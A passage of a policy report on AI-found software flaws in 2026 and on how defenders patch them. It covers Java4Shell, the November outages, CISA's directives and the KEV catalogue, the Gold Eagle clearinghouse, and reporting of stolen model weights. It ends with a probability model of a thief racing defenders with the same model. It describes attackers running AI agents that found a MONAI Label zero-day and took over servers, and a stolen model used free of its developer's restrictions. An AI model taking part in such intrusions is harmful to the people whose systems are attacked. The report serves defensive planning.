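Less than four weeks after the PHP release, Calif published details of a critical flaw in Java, the language Log4j is written in. The flaw, CVE-2026-114938 or "Java4Shell", was in OpenJDK, the free software that many companies use to run Java programs. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) says that 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java. Some of these companies may not have had a machine that an attacker could take over.

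Quang Luong, a researcher at Calif, found the flaw in about an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He was working on an attack against a phone maker's products at the time, according to *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026). He needed two more hours to build a first working attack, and the AI use cost less than $200 in total. These figures leave out his salary, training and any earlier searches that found nothing, but they show how little a skilled person now needs to spend to find and exploit a flaw in software that banks and airlines run on.

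Calif reported the flaw privately and held back the details until a fix was ready. On November 17 the OpenJDK project published its advisory, and Oracle, the company that leads Java's development, released repaired versions. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Oracle's update that day covered 652 flaws across its products. That evening CISA issued an alert telling organisations to start with internet-facing systems and to look for copies of Java bundled inside other companies' products.

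An attacker could use the flaw to crash a Java program, read parts of its memory as with Heartbleed, or take control of the server. Calif reported that an attacker needed no password to take over several widely used products, including the login system Keycloak and the office tools Jira and Confluence. For others, such as the search program Elasticsearch, the attacker first needed an account.

### How easily attackers could use it

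The flaw was in an optimization that Java uses only on certain processors, so machines with other chips, such as ARM, were not affected. Calif also acknowledged that no single attack works everywhere. Attackers have to adapt their methods to each product and its configuration. The firm kept its attacks on individual products secret to give people time to update.

Condon (2026), writing for VulnCheck in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, described thousands of organisations making a huge effort over a flaw with "high prevalence, high drama, and comparatively low exploitability". She thought that teasing such flaws in advance looked more like marketing than a sincere attempt to assess the risk, but she accepted that the flaw was real and that attackers could use it with enough work. The official scores also differed. Oracle rated the flaw 8.1 ("high") and Calif rated it 9.2 ("critical"), apparently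 because they used different versions of the same scale.

Others tested the claim independently. Schwartz and Bar (2026) wrote in *CVE-2026-114938 OpenJDK RCE (Java4Shell)* that their company, Wiz, had proved remote attacks feasible against three common Java programs. Gal Elbaz of the security firm Oligo told Otto that attackers would have to allow for hardware and settings, but that these barriers were "clearly surmountable".

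The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over how much protection the extra work gives, which depends on the attacker. A criminal who wants to hit 10,000 companies with one program will probably choose an easier flaw. A spy with one target needs to adapt the attack only once, and Calif says that AI agents built most of its attacks nearly on their own.

Nobody had reported a real attack using the flaw by the evening of November 17, and CISA had not added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. On December 2, *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (Paganini, 2026) was still advising security teams on what to check.

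### More fixes than staff can install

The PHP and Java updates were the best known of many that year. The 100,000 CVE entries published by November 13 average about 315 a day. No organisation runs all the affected software, but each has to work out which entries apply to it. At one minute per entry, reading all the new ones would take one person more than five hours a day.

Software makers' releases grew too. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release. Bundles of this size are hard to test. If a program stops working after an update with 600 changes, its owner can't easily tell which change caused the failure, and usually can't remove that change and keep the rest.

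Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help with patching. A large bank can afford this, although new contractors need time to learn which systems they can safely restart. A town council or a small hospital doesn't have the resources to do the same, and in a surge it would be competing with banks to hire the same specialists.

### The outages of mid-November

Between November 12 and 17, at least nine large organisations suffered failures that made the news. Some commentators and politicians blamed hurried security patching. But software engineer Hochstein (2026), who listed the incidents in *Incidents in the news*, found only one, at the NSA, that anyone had explicitly reported as linked to security patching.

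| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause | Link to security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other office services | Partly a failure during a server upgrade | Suspected only |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Communications network; flights across the US held on the ground | New network equipment in Arkansas | None reported |
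| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments between banks | A software bug in the bank's own systems | Suspected only |
| November 17 | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update | Suspected only |
| November 17 | NSA | Internal network for classified messages | Patches for PHP | Confirmed by officials |

The FAA's failure began when staff replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system, officials told ABC News (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Microsoft and Apple both blamed their outages on changes to their own systems, but neither explanation, as reported, mentioned a security flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" sign that the outages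 were connected or that criminals were behind them.

The NSA's network outage was clearly linked to patching. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to "come back up" after staff patched them, and several other sources gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days and delayed the opening of some buildings, although two people familiar with the matter said that it did not harm intelligence work on the Middle East. In October the NSA had urged everyone to patch PHP. Few organisations have more technical staff than the NSA, so similar accidents are likely elsewhere.

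A common cause for the whole cluster is much less certain. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress that work on security flaws caused the outages, and Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch. But the head of research at Downdetector, a website where users report outages, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Downdetector received 6.4 million American reports that week, but that number mostly reflects how many people use Microsoft, Chase and Apple, and is a poor measure of how often updates fail.

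Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that methods of finding flaws had improved dramatically while methods of fixing them had not kept up. This makes the officials' account plausible, but his colleague Vasant Dhar correctly objected that nobody had fully explained the outages. To settle the matter, the companies would have to publish how many updates they installed each month, how many were security fixes, and how many of each kind failed. Without those numbers, only the NSA's outage, out of the five, can fairly be blamed on emergency patching.

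The disruption also includes the websites that organisations deliberately shut down on October 21. Visitors could not use these sites either, though their owners chose when to shut them down and knew how to restore them.

### Whether to test first

An organisation that tests a fix before installing it is less likely to break its own systems but stays vulnerable for longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a break-in would cost a company $20 million and an outage $1 million. One untested fix in 50 causes an outage, and two days of testing catch 80% of the faulty ones. Testing then saves an average of $16,000 per fix in outage costs (0.02 × 0.8 × $1 million).

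| | Public web server under attack | Internal server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in per day without the fix | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting two days | $40,000 | $400 |
| Expected saving from testing | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Install at once | Test first |

The same company can therefore be right to rush a fix onto one machine and delay it on another. A model theft would raise the chance of a break-in by an unknown amount, so rushing the fix would be right for more machines.

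The risk of an outage accumulates over many fixes. If each untested fix has a 2% chance of causing an outage, 50 fixes carry a 64% chance of at least one, and 200 carry a 98% chance. Testing each fix as described above would lower the figure for 50 fixes to 18%. A company that skips testing in one emergency will usually avoid an outage, but one that skips it every week for a year will probably have at least one.

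The company can avoid choosing between the two by installing a fix on a few machines, watching them for an hour, and then continuing with the rest. This would reveal a failure like the NSA's, where systems did not restart, but not one that slowly corrupts records. The company can also block suspicious traffic or disconnect a system while testing the fix. Elbaz recommended temporary protections of this kind for Java.

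### Did more flaws lead to more break-ins?

Attackers made many attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, but few were known to have succeeded. By the morning of October 26, the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab's decoy machines and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. That afternoon there was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr gave "a firm 'No'" when asked whether attackers could exploit the flaws reliably and indiscriminately.

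On October 23, Palo Alto Networks said that an attack on a European government agency was connected to the flaws. It withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. Such mistakes are easy to make when everyone is looking for attacks that use the same flaws, and they can inflate counts of break-ins.

Although there was no catastrophe, other evidence suggests that the threat was serious. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful takeovers of decoy servers. He had set up the servers to be easy targets, so the takeovers prove that the attack works but not that it works everywhere. Trail of Bits built an unpublished attack that its chief executive, Dan Guido, called "production-grade", meaning that it worked on ordinary, busy servers. A capable thief could build a similar attack.

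Attackers also seemed to be improving. The Delft lab saw its busiest hour yet on October 26, five days after the fix, and 171 of the addresses had moved from probing to sending programs to run on the victim's machine. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, who reviewed these figures, warned that a working attack on standard WordPress sites would make the situation much worse.

All this is good evidence that the discovery of two very serious flaws did not cause a wave of break-ins in the first week. Attackers had also used very few of the published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. An attacker who finds a flaw still has most of his work ahead of him, and he doesn't need new flaws if an old one or a stolen password is enough to get in.

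But, as with Heartbleed and Log4Shell, there is little evidence about careful spies, and someone was already trying to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the fix. Most attackers that autumn also lacked an unrestricted copy of a leading model. A thief who had one could use it to adapt attacks on each flaw to each target much faster.

### Choosing by exposure

In the first months of the flood, organisations usually responded by trying to install every patch faster. After about half a year, they were starting to choose patches by exposure: whether an attacker can reach the machine, whether the flaw works in that machine's configuration, and how much harm a break-in would do. CISA's advice to begin with internet-facing copies of Java follows the same reasoning.

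Suppose a company has 1,000 servers that run Java, and 300 of them have processors on which Java4Shell does not work. If 40 of the remaining 700 are reachable from the internet, staff can patch those 40 on the first day and test the fix properly before installing it on the other 660. A severity score alone would have given all 1,000 servers the same priority.

The method depends on an accurate inventory, which many operators lacked on October 21. It can also fail if an attacker gets inside the network by another route. WannaCry spread between computers that were not reachable from the internet, so operators can delay patching the 660 servers for a few days but not for a year.

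In a surge, prioritising patches by exposure works better than prioritising them by known attacks, as the KEV catalogue does. Defenders would know which of their machines the thief could reach, even though they could not see his list of flaws.

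## What CISA and other agencies can order, and of whom

CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies but to almost no one else. Its November alert about Java4Shell was advice, which most recipients were free to ignore. A patching surge would depend mainly on hospitals, banks, utilities and software makers, so a CISA coordinator would mostly have to rely on requests.

### Orders for agencies, advice for everyone else

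CISA can issue two kinds of orders. A *binding operational directive* sets standing rules, and an *emergency directive* addresses one urgent threat, as the Log4Shell directive did. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the newest standing directive, federal law requires agencies to comply but exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. CISA therefore could not issue orders for the classified NSA network that failed in November. The new directive doesn't directly bind contractors either, so CISA told agencies to check that their contracts allow them to comply.

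Even these orders are weakly enforced. An earlier directive required agencies to report whether they had fixed the flaws on CISA's list but set no penalty for missing a deadline, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* points out.

CISA may issue an emergency directive over a threat that it reasonably suspects but has not confirmed. In July 2020 it gave agencies 24 hours to protect Windows servers from a newly announced flaw. It knew of no attacks, but expected attackers to study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. If the theft of a model led to a surge of patches, CISA could use the same power to order agencies to fix the most serious flaws before anyone had exploited them.

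Outside the federal government, CISA publishes alerts and offers free scanning. AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, reports that the agency "strongly encouraged" states and infrastructure operators to adopt the new directive's methods. CISA can also compel internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable machine in critical infrastructure, but only to warn the owner. In 2023 it sent warnings about 1,754 devices open to ransomware, and owners patched, shielded or disconnected 852 of them (49%). Unlike the Heartbleed email experiment, this programme had no control group, so nobody knows how many owners would have acted without a warning.

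Some other agencies can order private companies to act, but only in the industries they regulate. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, has imposed security rules on major pipelines since a ransomware attack stopped one in 2021. A surge coordinator who wanted private industry to be bound by orders would need several such regulators to issue them within days, and the orders would still not cover most companies.

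### The June 2026 directive on patching by risk

CISA issued BOD 26-04 on June 10, 2026, replacing two older directives. The first, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix those rated high. The second, from 2021, created the KEV catalogue and usually gave agencies two weeks to fix a recent flaw listed there. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by severity score (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*).

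They now answer four questions. Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network? Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can attackers reliably automate an attack, from finding targets to breaking in? Does a successful attack give them total or only partial control of the software? The answers produce 16 combinations. *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists them with their deadlines.

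| Machine reachable by outsiders | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and a search for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and a search for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and a search for intruders |
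| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

The search for intruders fills a gap in the response to Heartbleed, when most operators did little beyond patching. The directive also requires agencies to identify every machine that outsiders can reach and to confirm their internet addresses each quarter (CISA, 2026). Defenders would need this inventory in a surge.

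Agencies don't have to meet the new deadlines in every case until about December 7, so there is no record yet of how well they meet them. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs welcomed the end of ranking by severity score but asked who would make sure agencies assess their risks properly, since CISA has lost so much money and staff.

The question about automation will be hard to answer after a model theft, because whether attackers can automate an attack depends on their tools. Calif found that an attack on Java4Shell had to be adapted to each product, which would suggest a "no". If the stolen model can do the adapting, the answer might become "yes". For a flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine and is not in the KEV catalogue, the deadline would then fall from 14 days to three. CISA publishes an answer for each flaw, so it would have to review those answers soon after a theft, probably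 for thousands of flaws.

### Why the KEV catalogue comes too late

CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only if the flaw has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. This filter is sensible in ordinary times because attackers never use most published flaws, and an agency that treated 300 new flaws a day as urgent would soon stop treating any as urgent.

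A surge is meant to fix flaws before anyone exploits them, so a successful one would add almost no entries to the KEV catalogue, and most of its fixes would get the longer deadlines. For example, an automatable flaw that gives total control of an internal server has a deadline of three days if it is in the catalogue and 60 if it isn't. CISA would also be slow to add flaws exploited by a careful thief, because he would use each one on a few targets and try to leave no evidence.

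The PHP emergency shows that a patching deadline can fall days after attacks begin, even when the attacks are easy to detect. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on October 27 that agencies had to install the fix by October 29. That was 12 days after the first known attempt to exploit the flaws and eight days after the fix came out. DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026) reported that the order added urgency to repairs around the world, although it was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

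Companies outside the government often leave KEV flaws open too. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, as cited by Tenable, which sells tools for finding unpatched machines.

CISA could deal with the timing problem by issuing an emergency directive with a separate, temporary list of surge fixes. The list would have to be short, because agencies given several hundred fixes would again have to guess which to install first.

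### CISA's staff and the flaw databases

By June 2025 CISA had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce (Geller 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). Hiring resumed in 2026, and in September the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). They would replace about a quarter of those who had left, and would need time to learn the work.

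CISA has also lacked a permanent director throughout President Trump's second term. In November he nominated a cybersecurity executive from the software company Palantir, who could face steep odds in the Senate (Geller, 2026, *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA*). Later that month the White House replaced its national cyber director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*).

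The departure of Lindsey Cerkovnik, who ran CISA's response to software flaws, may matter more for a surge. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it on October 23, two days after the PHP release, in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*. A coordinator has to know whom to call at dozens of software makers and have those people's trust, which a successor can't acquire in a week.

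The agency's workload has grown in the meantime. For every CVE entry, CISA publishes whether an attack can be automated and how much control an attacker gains. With an average of about 315 new entries a day in 2026, that requires about 630 assessments a day. In September it stopped publishing weekly roundups of new flaws and focused on helping organisations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). This was probably the right choice, since few people could have read a weekly list of more than 2,000 flaws.

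CISA also pays for the CVE system, which the non-profit MITRE runs. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it. If CVE numbering stopped during a surge, defenders could no longer be sure that two reports described the same flaw, and the directive's deadlines, which depend on CVE entries, would be hard to apply.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, where it adds details such as severity scores and affected versions to CVE entries. Many companies' scanning products use these details to match a flaw to the software on a machine, so the people who need to fix a flaw can miss it if the details are missing. NIST's analysts fell thousands of entries behind in 2024, before AI tools began finding flaws in bulk.

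### The executive order and Gold Eagle

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

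The arrangement applies to "covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a threshold set through secret tests. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order mentions access for "the Federal Government" but doesn't name the agencies that may run a model. CISA has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate, but the order doesn't guarantee that CISA's own analysts can use them. If they couldn't, CISA would coordinate a surge using findings that only the developer or the NSA could reproduce.

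The order rules out using this section to require a licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary arrangement leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. It also says that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but it gives no legal basis for that demand.

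The part of the order most useful in a surge is a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA. It is meant to keep searchers from duplicating each other's work, check what they find, and coordinate the fixes. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It does not order companies to make repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

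In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a Gold Eagle tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps check findings (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' views that the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. If Gold Eagle records which reports describe the same flaw and which model found it in each case, CISA could also calculate how much separate AI searches overlap, a figure nobody has published so far.

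The clearinghouse's main weak points are money and secrecy. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for it. The Service also warned that collecting sensitive data about models and threats makes the federal systems that hold it a target. A thief who broke into the clearinghouse during a surge might learn what the defenders had found and which fixes were still missing.

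### Whether a developer must report stolen weights

One aim of the executive order is protection from theft by adversaries, but the order doesn't require developers to report a theft. The accord that six AI companies signed with the president in September doesn't seem to add such a requirement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight.

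A 2022 law on critical infrastructure may require AI developers to tell CISA about the theft of a model. Companies covered by the law will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once CISA completes the detailed rule, which it was still finalising in September 2026. CISA's definition of covered companies will determine whether a particular AI developer has to report.

California requires large developers to report certain incidents to a state office within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. By then it would be far too late for a patching surge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, allows five days to report a serious security breach to the EU's AI Office and gives the theft of weights as an example. An American developer might therefore have to report a theft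 to the EU before any rule required it to tell CISA.

Publicly traded companies must also disclose a cyber incident to the public within four business days of judging it material to investors, which could disrupt a surge. The Attorney General can delay this if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A publicly traded developer that wanted a quiet phase would need the Attorney General's approval for a delay almost at once.

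### Britain, the Five Eyes and the European Union

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on a "patch wave" in May 2026. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. Neither binds private companies. The British centre only advises, but separate regulators can give orders to operators of essential services such as power and water, and can fine them up to £17 million.

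The European Union has gone further by regulating software makers. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and applies in stages.

| Date | What makers must do |
|---|---|
| From September 11, 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security |
| From December 11, 2027 | Meet the remaining requirements, including fixing flaws without delay and supplying security updates |

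A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and details within 72 hours. It must submit a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. These requirements also cover products already on the market. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

Like the KEV catalogue, the EU's reporting duty covers only flaws that someone has exploited, so makers would not have to report the hundreds of unexploited flaws that a surge turned up. One advantage is that the EU's collection of flaws without fixes should stay much smaller than China's, because the Chinese 48-hour rule also covers unexploited flaws.

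From the end of 2027, the Act will be more useful in a surge because national authorities will be able to act against a maker that neglects a known flaw, though they still won't be able to make a small business install the update.

### The FBI in private servers, 2021

US authorities went furthest into private companies' servers in April 2021. Hackers had used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email, to break into tens of thousands of servers and leave programs that let them return. Microsoft released fixes for the flaws on March 2. Many owners removed the hackers' programs, but hundreds did not, apparently because they didn't know about the intrusion or weren't able to remove them.

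A federal court in Houston allowed the FBI to enter those servers without asking the owners first. The FBI copied the hackers' programs as evidence, deleted them from hundreds of machines, and then tried to notify the owners. It did not install Microsoft's fixes, so the servers could be broken into again, and it did not look for anything else the hackers had left.

The FBI relied on a rule that lets one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country. The rule probably can't be used to protect computers that are unpatched but have not been hacked. In a 2024 operation against Russian military hackers, the FBI also changed settings on infected home and office routers to block remote access until the owners could secure them, but the hackers already controlled those routers.

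### The case for and against wider powers

One argument for wider powers is that an unpatched machine can harm people other than its owner. A hospital that fails to patch puts its patients at risk, yet before WannaCry, NHS Digital could only send alerts. The reaction to the Federal Trade Commission's threat over Log4j also suggests that some companies respond better to an order than to advice.

The main objection to letting an agency install fixes itself is that only the owner knows what else runs on the machine. If the FBI pushed an update to 100,000 servers and it broke 2% of them, it would cause 2,000 outages in a day, some perhaps in hospitals, and the owners would have no chance to prepare. Even the NSA couldn't avoid such a failure on its own network. Companies might also share less information with an agency that could enter their systems at will.

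An order that lets the owner choose the method avoids much of this. A regulator could let a power company choose between updating, applying a temporary protection and disconnecting the system, as CISA did with agencies over Log4Shell. The power could be limited to exposed machines in critical infrastructure and expire after a few weeks. But CISA is still replacing a quarter of the people it lost and could not check compliance at thousands of companies, so for now it would gain more from staff than from wider powers.

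The exception is a requirement that developers confidentially report stolen weights to CISA within about a day. It would affect only a handful of companies and cost them little. Without it, CISA might not learn of the theft until the attacks began.

### Flaws that governments want to keep

The NSA helped design the clearinghouse, but it also needs unfixed flaws, such as the one behind its EternalBlue tool, to break into foreign computers. Since the loss of that tool, the US government has published its rules for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. A board from several agencies, which normally meets once a month, weighs the flaw's intelligence value against the risk to the public. The government disclosed 39 flaws under this process in 2023, according to the first public count, but did not reveal how many it kept.

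The process suits a few dozen flaws a year, but during a surge officials might have to decide on hundreds in a week. The executive order does not settle whether an agency may hold back a flaw that the clearinghouse finds. If software makers suspected agencies could, some would prefer to work directly with the developer, and CISA would no longer see all of the effort.

Intelligence agencies have a reason to keep some flaws secret, since a patching surge would destroy some of their access to hostile states' networks, perhaps while they were trying to find the thief. But a secret flaw is worth keeping only while others are unlikely to find it, and the theft of the model makes that much less certain. The NSA could test this by running the developer's copy of the model many times on the software containing each flaw the agency holds. If the model finds a flaw even once, the thief may find it too,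 and the agency should tell the software's maker immediately.

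## The race in numbers when both sides hold the same model

When a thief and the defenders have the same AI model, whether the defenders patch a given flaw before the thief exploits it depends on how fast each side searches, how long a fix takes and how quickly people install it. Researchers have measured some of these speeds and can only guess at the others, but even rough guesses suggest that defenders gain more from starting early than from searching faster.

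### How soon attackers use a flaw

Mandiant, a Google security business that investigates break-ins, calculates the *time to exploit*, the average time between a fix's release and the first attack on the flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects Mandiant's figures for earlier years, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the latest estimate.

| Period | Average days from fix to first attack |
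|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the fix came out. The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and a few zero-days that spies exploited for months can lower it greatly. It therefore doesn't mean that a typical flaw is attacked a week before its fix.

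The security company VulnCheck uses another measure, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day the CVE entry was published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) put this share at 23.6% in 2024 and 28.96% in 2025. It fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026* (2026). By this measure, attackers first used about three-quarters of exploited flaws after that day, and the share shows no steady trend.

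AI probably explains little of the fall in Mandiant's figures, since Kutscher writes that Mandiant did not consider 2025 breaches the direct result of AI. Attackers could also move fast before the 2026 models existed. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported attempts to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in web software, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025.

The evidence for 2026 is stronger. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, took control of a first real server in under four hours and broke into at least 440 servers in 48 countries. In May, Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reported that criminals had planned to use a zero-day exploit, likely built with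 AI, against many victims at once. Google's John Hultquist explained that criminals benefit from using a zero-day quickly because they have to reveal themselves to the people they extort. A criminal who stole a model would probably also act quickly, whereas a spy could wait.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity concluded that leading models were "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage" in finding flaws first. But developers were then restricting what attackers could do with those models, and someone who stole a model would escape those restrictions.

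### Eleven minutes to a zero-day in MONAI Label

On November 20, 2026, Amazon described an attack in which AI agents found a zero-day themselves. The attacker used Cairn, an open-source program that directs teams of AI agents in testing computer systems. He gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and the single goal of taking control of them. Amazon linked him to China with moderate confidence. Amazon could read the agents' full history because he had left his server open to the internet (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*).

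The campaign began on September 8 and lasted about 48 hours, and most of it failed. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes two failed attempts, one that took 148 steps over 16 hours and another that took more than six hours. A third server ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. The agents went from first mapping the program to writing their own files on that server in about 11 minutes. They gained full control later, according to *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (Bureau of AI, 2026). The attacker then apparently used the flaw against a second university.

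The maintainers fixed the flaw on November 18, about ten weeks after the attack (Ferris, 2026, *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own*). Bureau of AI reported that users would get the fix in the next release. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on November 23 and gave federal agencies three days to act.

Comparing 11 minutes with ten weeks exaggerates the gap. The 11 minutes leave out almost a day of failed attempts on other servers, and the ten weeks include whatever time passed before Amazon told the maintainers. MONAI Label is also a specialised tool, and probably few people had searched it for flaws. But a thief could also look for neglected programs, and the agents worked faster than many security teams can check an alert, as Moses told Greig.

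### A race over one flaw

A simple calculation, with all inputs illustrative, can follow one flaw that both sides can find. The thief finds the flaw at rate *a* and the defenders at rate *d*. The calculation assumes that the chance of success is the same each day, however long the search has lasted, so a search that takes 30 days on average has a rate of 1/30 per day. Once the defenders find the flaw, they need *L* days to release a fix.

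The defenders win only if two things happen. They have to find the flaw first, which has a probability of d/(a + d). The thief must then fail to find it during the L days of repair, which has a probability of e^(−aL), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the thief finds the flaw before the fix comes out is therefore

1 − [d/(a + d)] × e^(−aL)

Suppose each side takes 30 days on average to find a flaw and a fix takes 14 days, the average for open-source flaws that maintainers had already patched in Project Glasswing. The defenders find the flaw first half the time. When they do, the chance that the thief doesn't find it before the fix is ready is e^(−14/30), or 0.627. The defenders therefore win 0.5 × 0.627, or 31%, of the time, and the thief wins 69%.

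If the defenders use more computing power and search ten times as fast as the thief, they find the flaw first in 10 of 11 cases. Their chance of winning rises to 0.909 × 0.627, or 57%, and the thief's falls to 43%. Even defenders who found every flaw instantly would lose 37% of the time, because the thief could still find the flaw during the two weeks it takes to repair.

The result is sensitive to the repair time. PHP's October fix took 71 days from the first serious report, and if every repair took that long, the thief would win 95% of the time against equally fast defenders. Variation between repairs matters much less. If repair times vary randomly around a 14-day average, as Cosandal and colleagues assume, the thief's chance of winning is 66%, compared with 69% if every repair takes exactly 14 days.

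A better model for both sides can leave the defenders worse off. If it halves each side's search time to 15 days but a fix still takes 14 days, the thief's chance rises from 69% to 80%. It stays at 69% only if the defenders also halve the repair time, to 7 days.

### A head start against more computing

Now suppose the defenders began searching with the model 90 days before the theft. A repair takes 14 days, so any flaw they found in the first 76 days has a fix by the day of the theft. The chance that they missed a given flaw during those 76 days is e^(−76/30), or 7.9%. The fix for a missed flaw arrives on average 30 days after the theft. The thief's search also averages 30 days, so he wins half of these races, or about 4% overall.

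The same reasoning gives the thief's chance of finding the flaw before its fix for other starting dates.

| Defenders start searching | Both sides equally fast | Defenders ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days after the theft | 80% | 64% |
| On the day of the theft | 69% | 43% |
| 14 days before the theft | 50% | 9% |
| 30 days before the theft | 29% | under 1% |
| 90 days before the theft | 4% | under 1% |

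If defenders and the thief search at equal speed, a head start of about 18 and a half days lowers the thief's chance as much as searching ten times as fast from the day of the theft. A nine-week head start, which Glasswing's partners had between the programme's announcement and the release of Fable 5, would reduce the thief's chance to about 10%. Computing power helps defenders much more once the head start is at least as long as the repair takes. With a 14-day head start, searching ten times as fast cuts the thief's chance from 50% to 9%.

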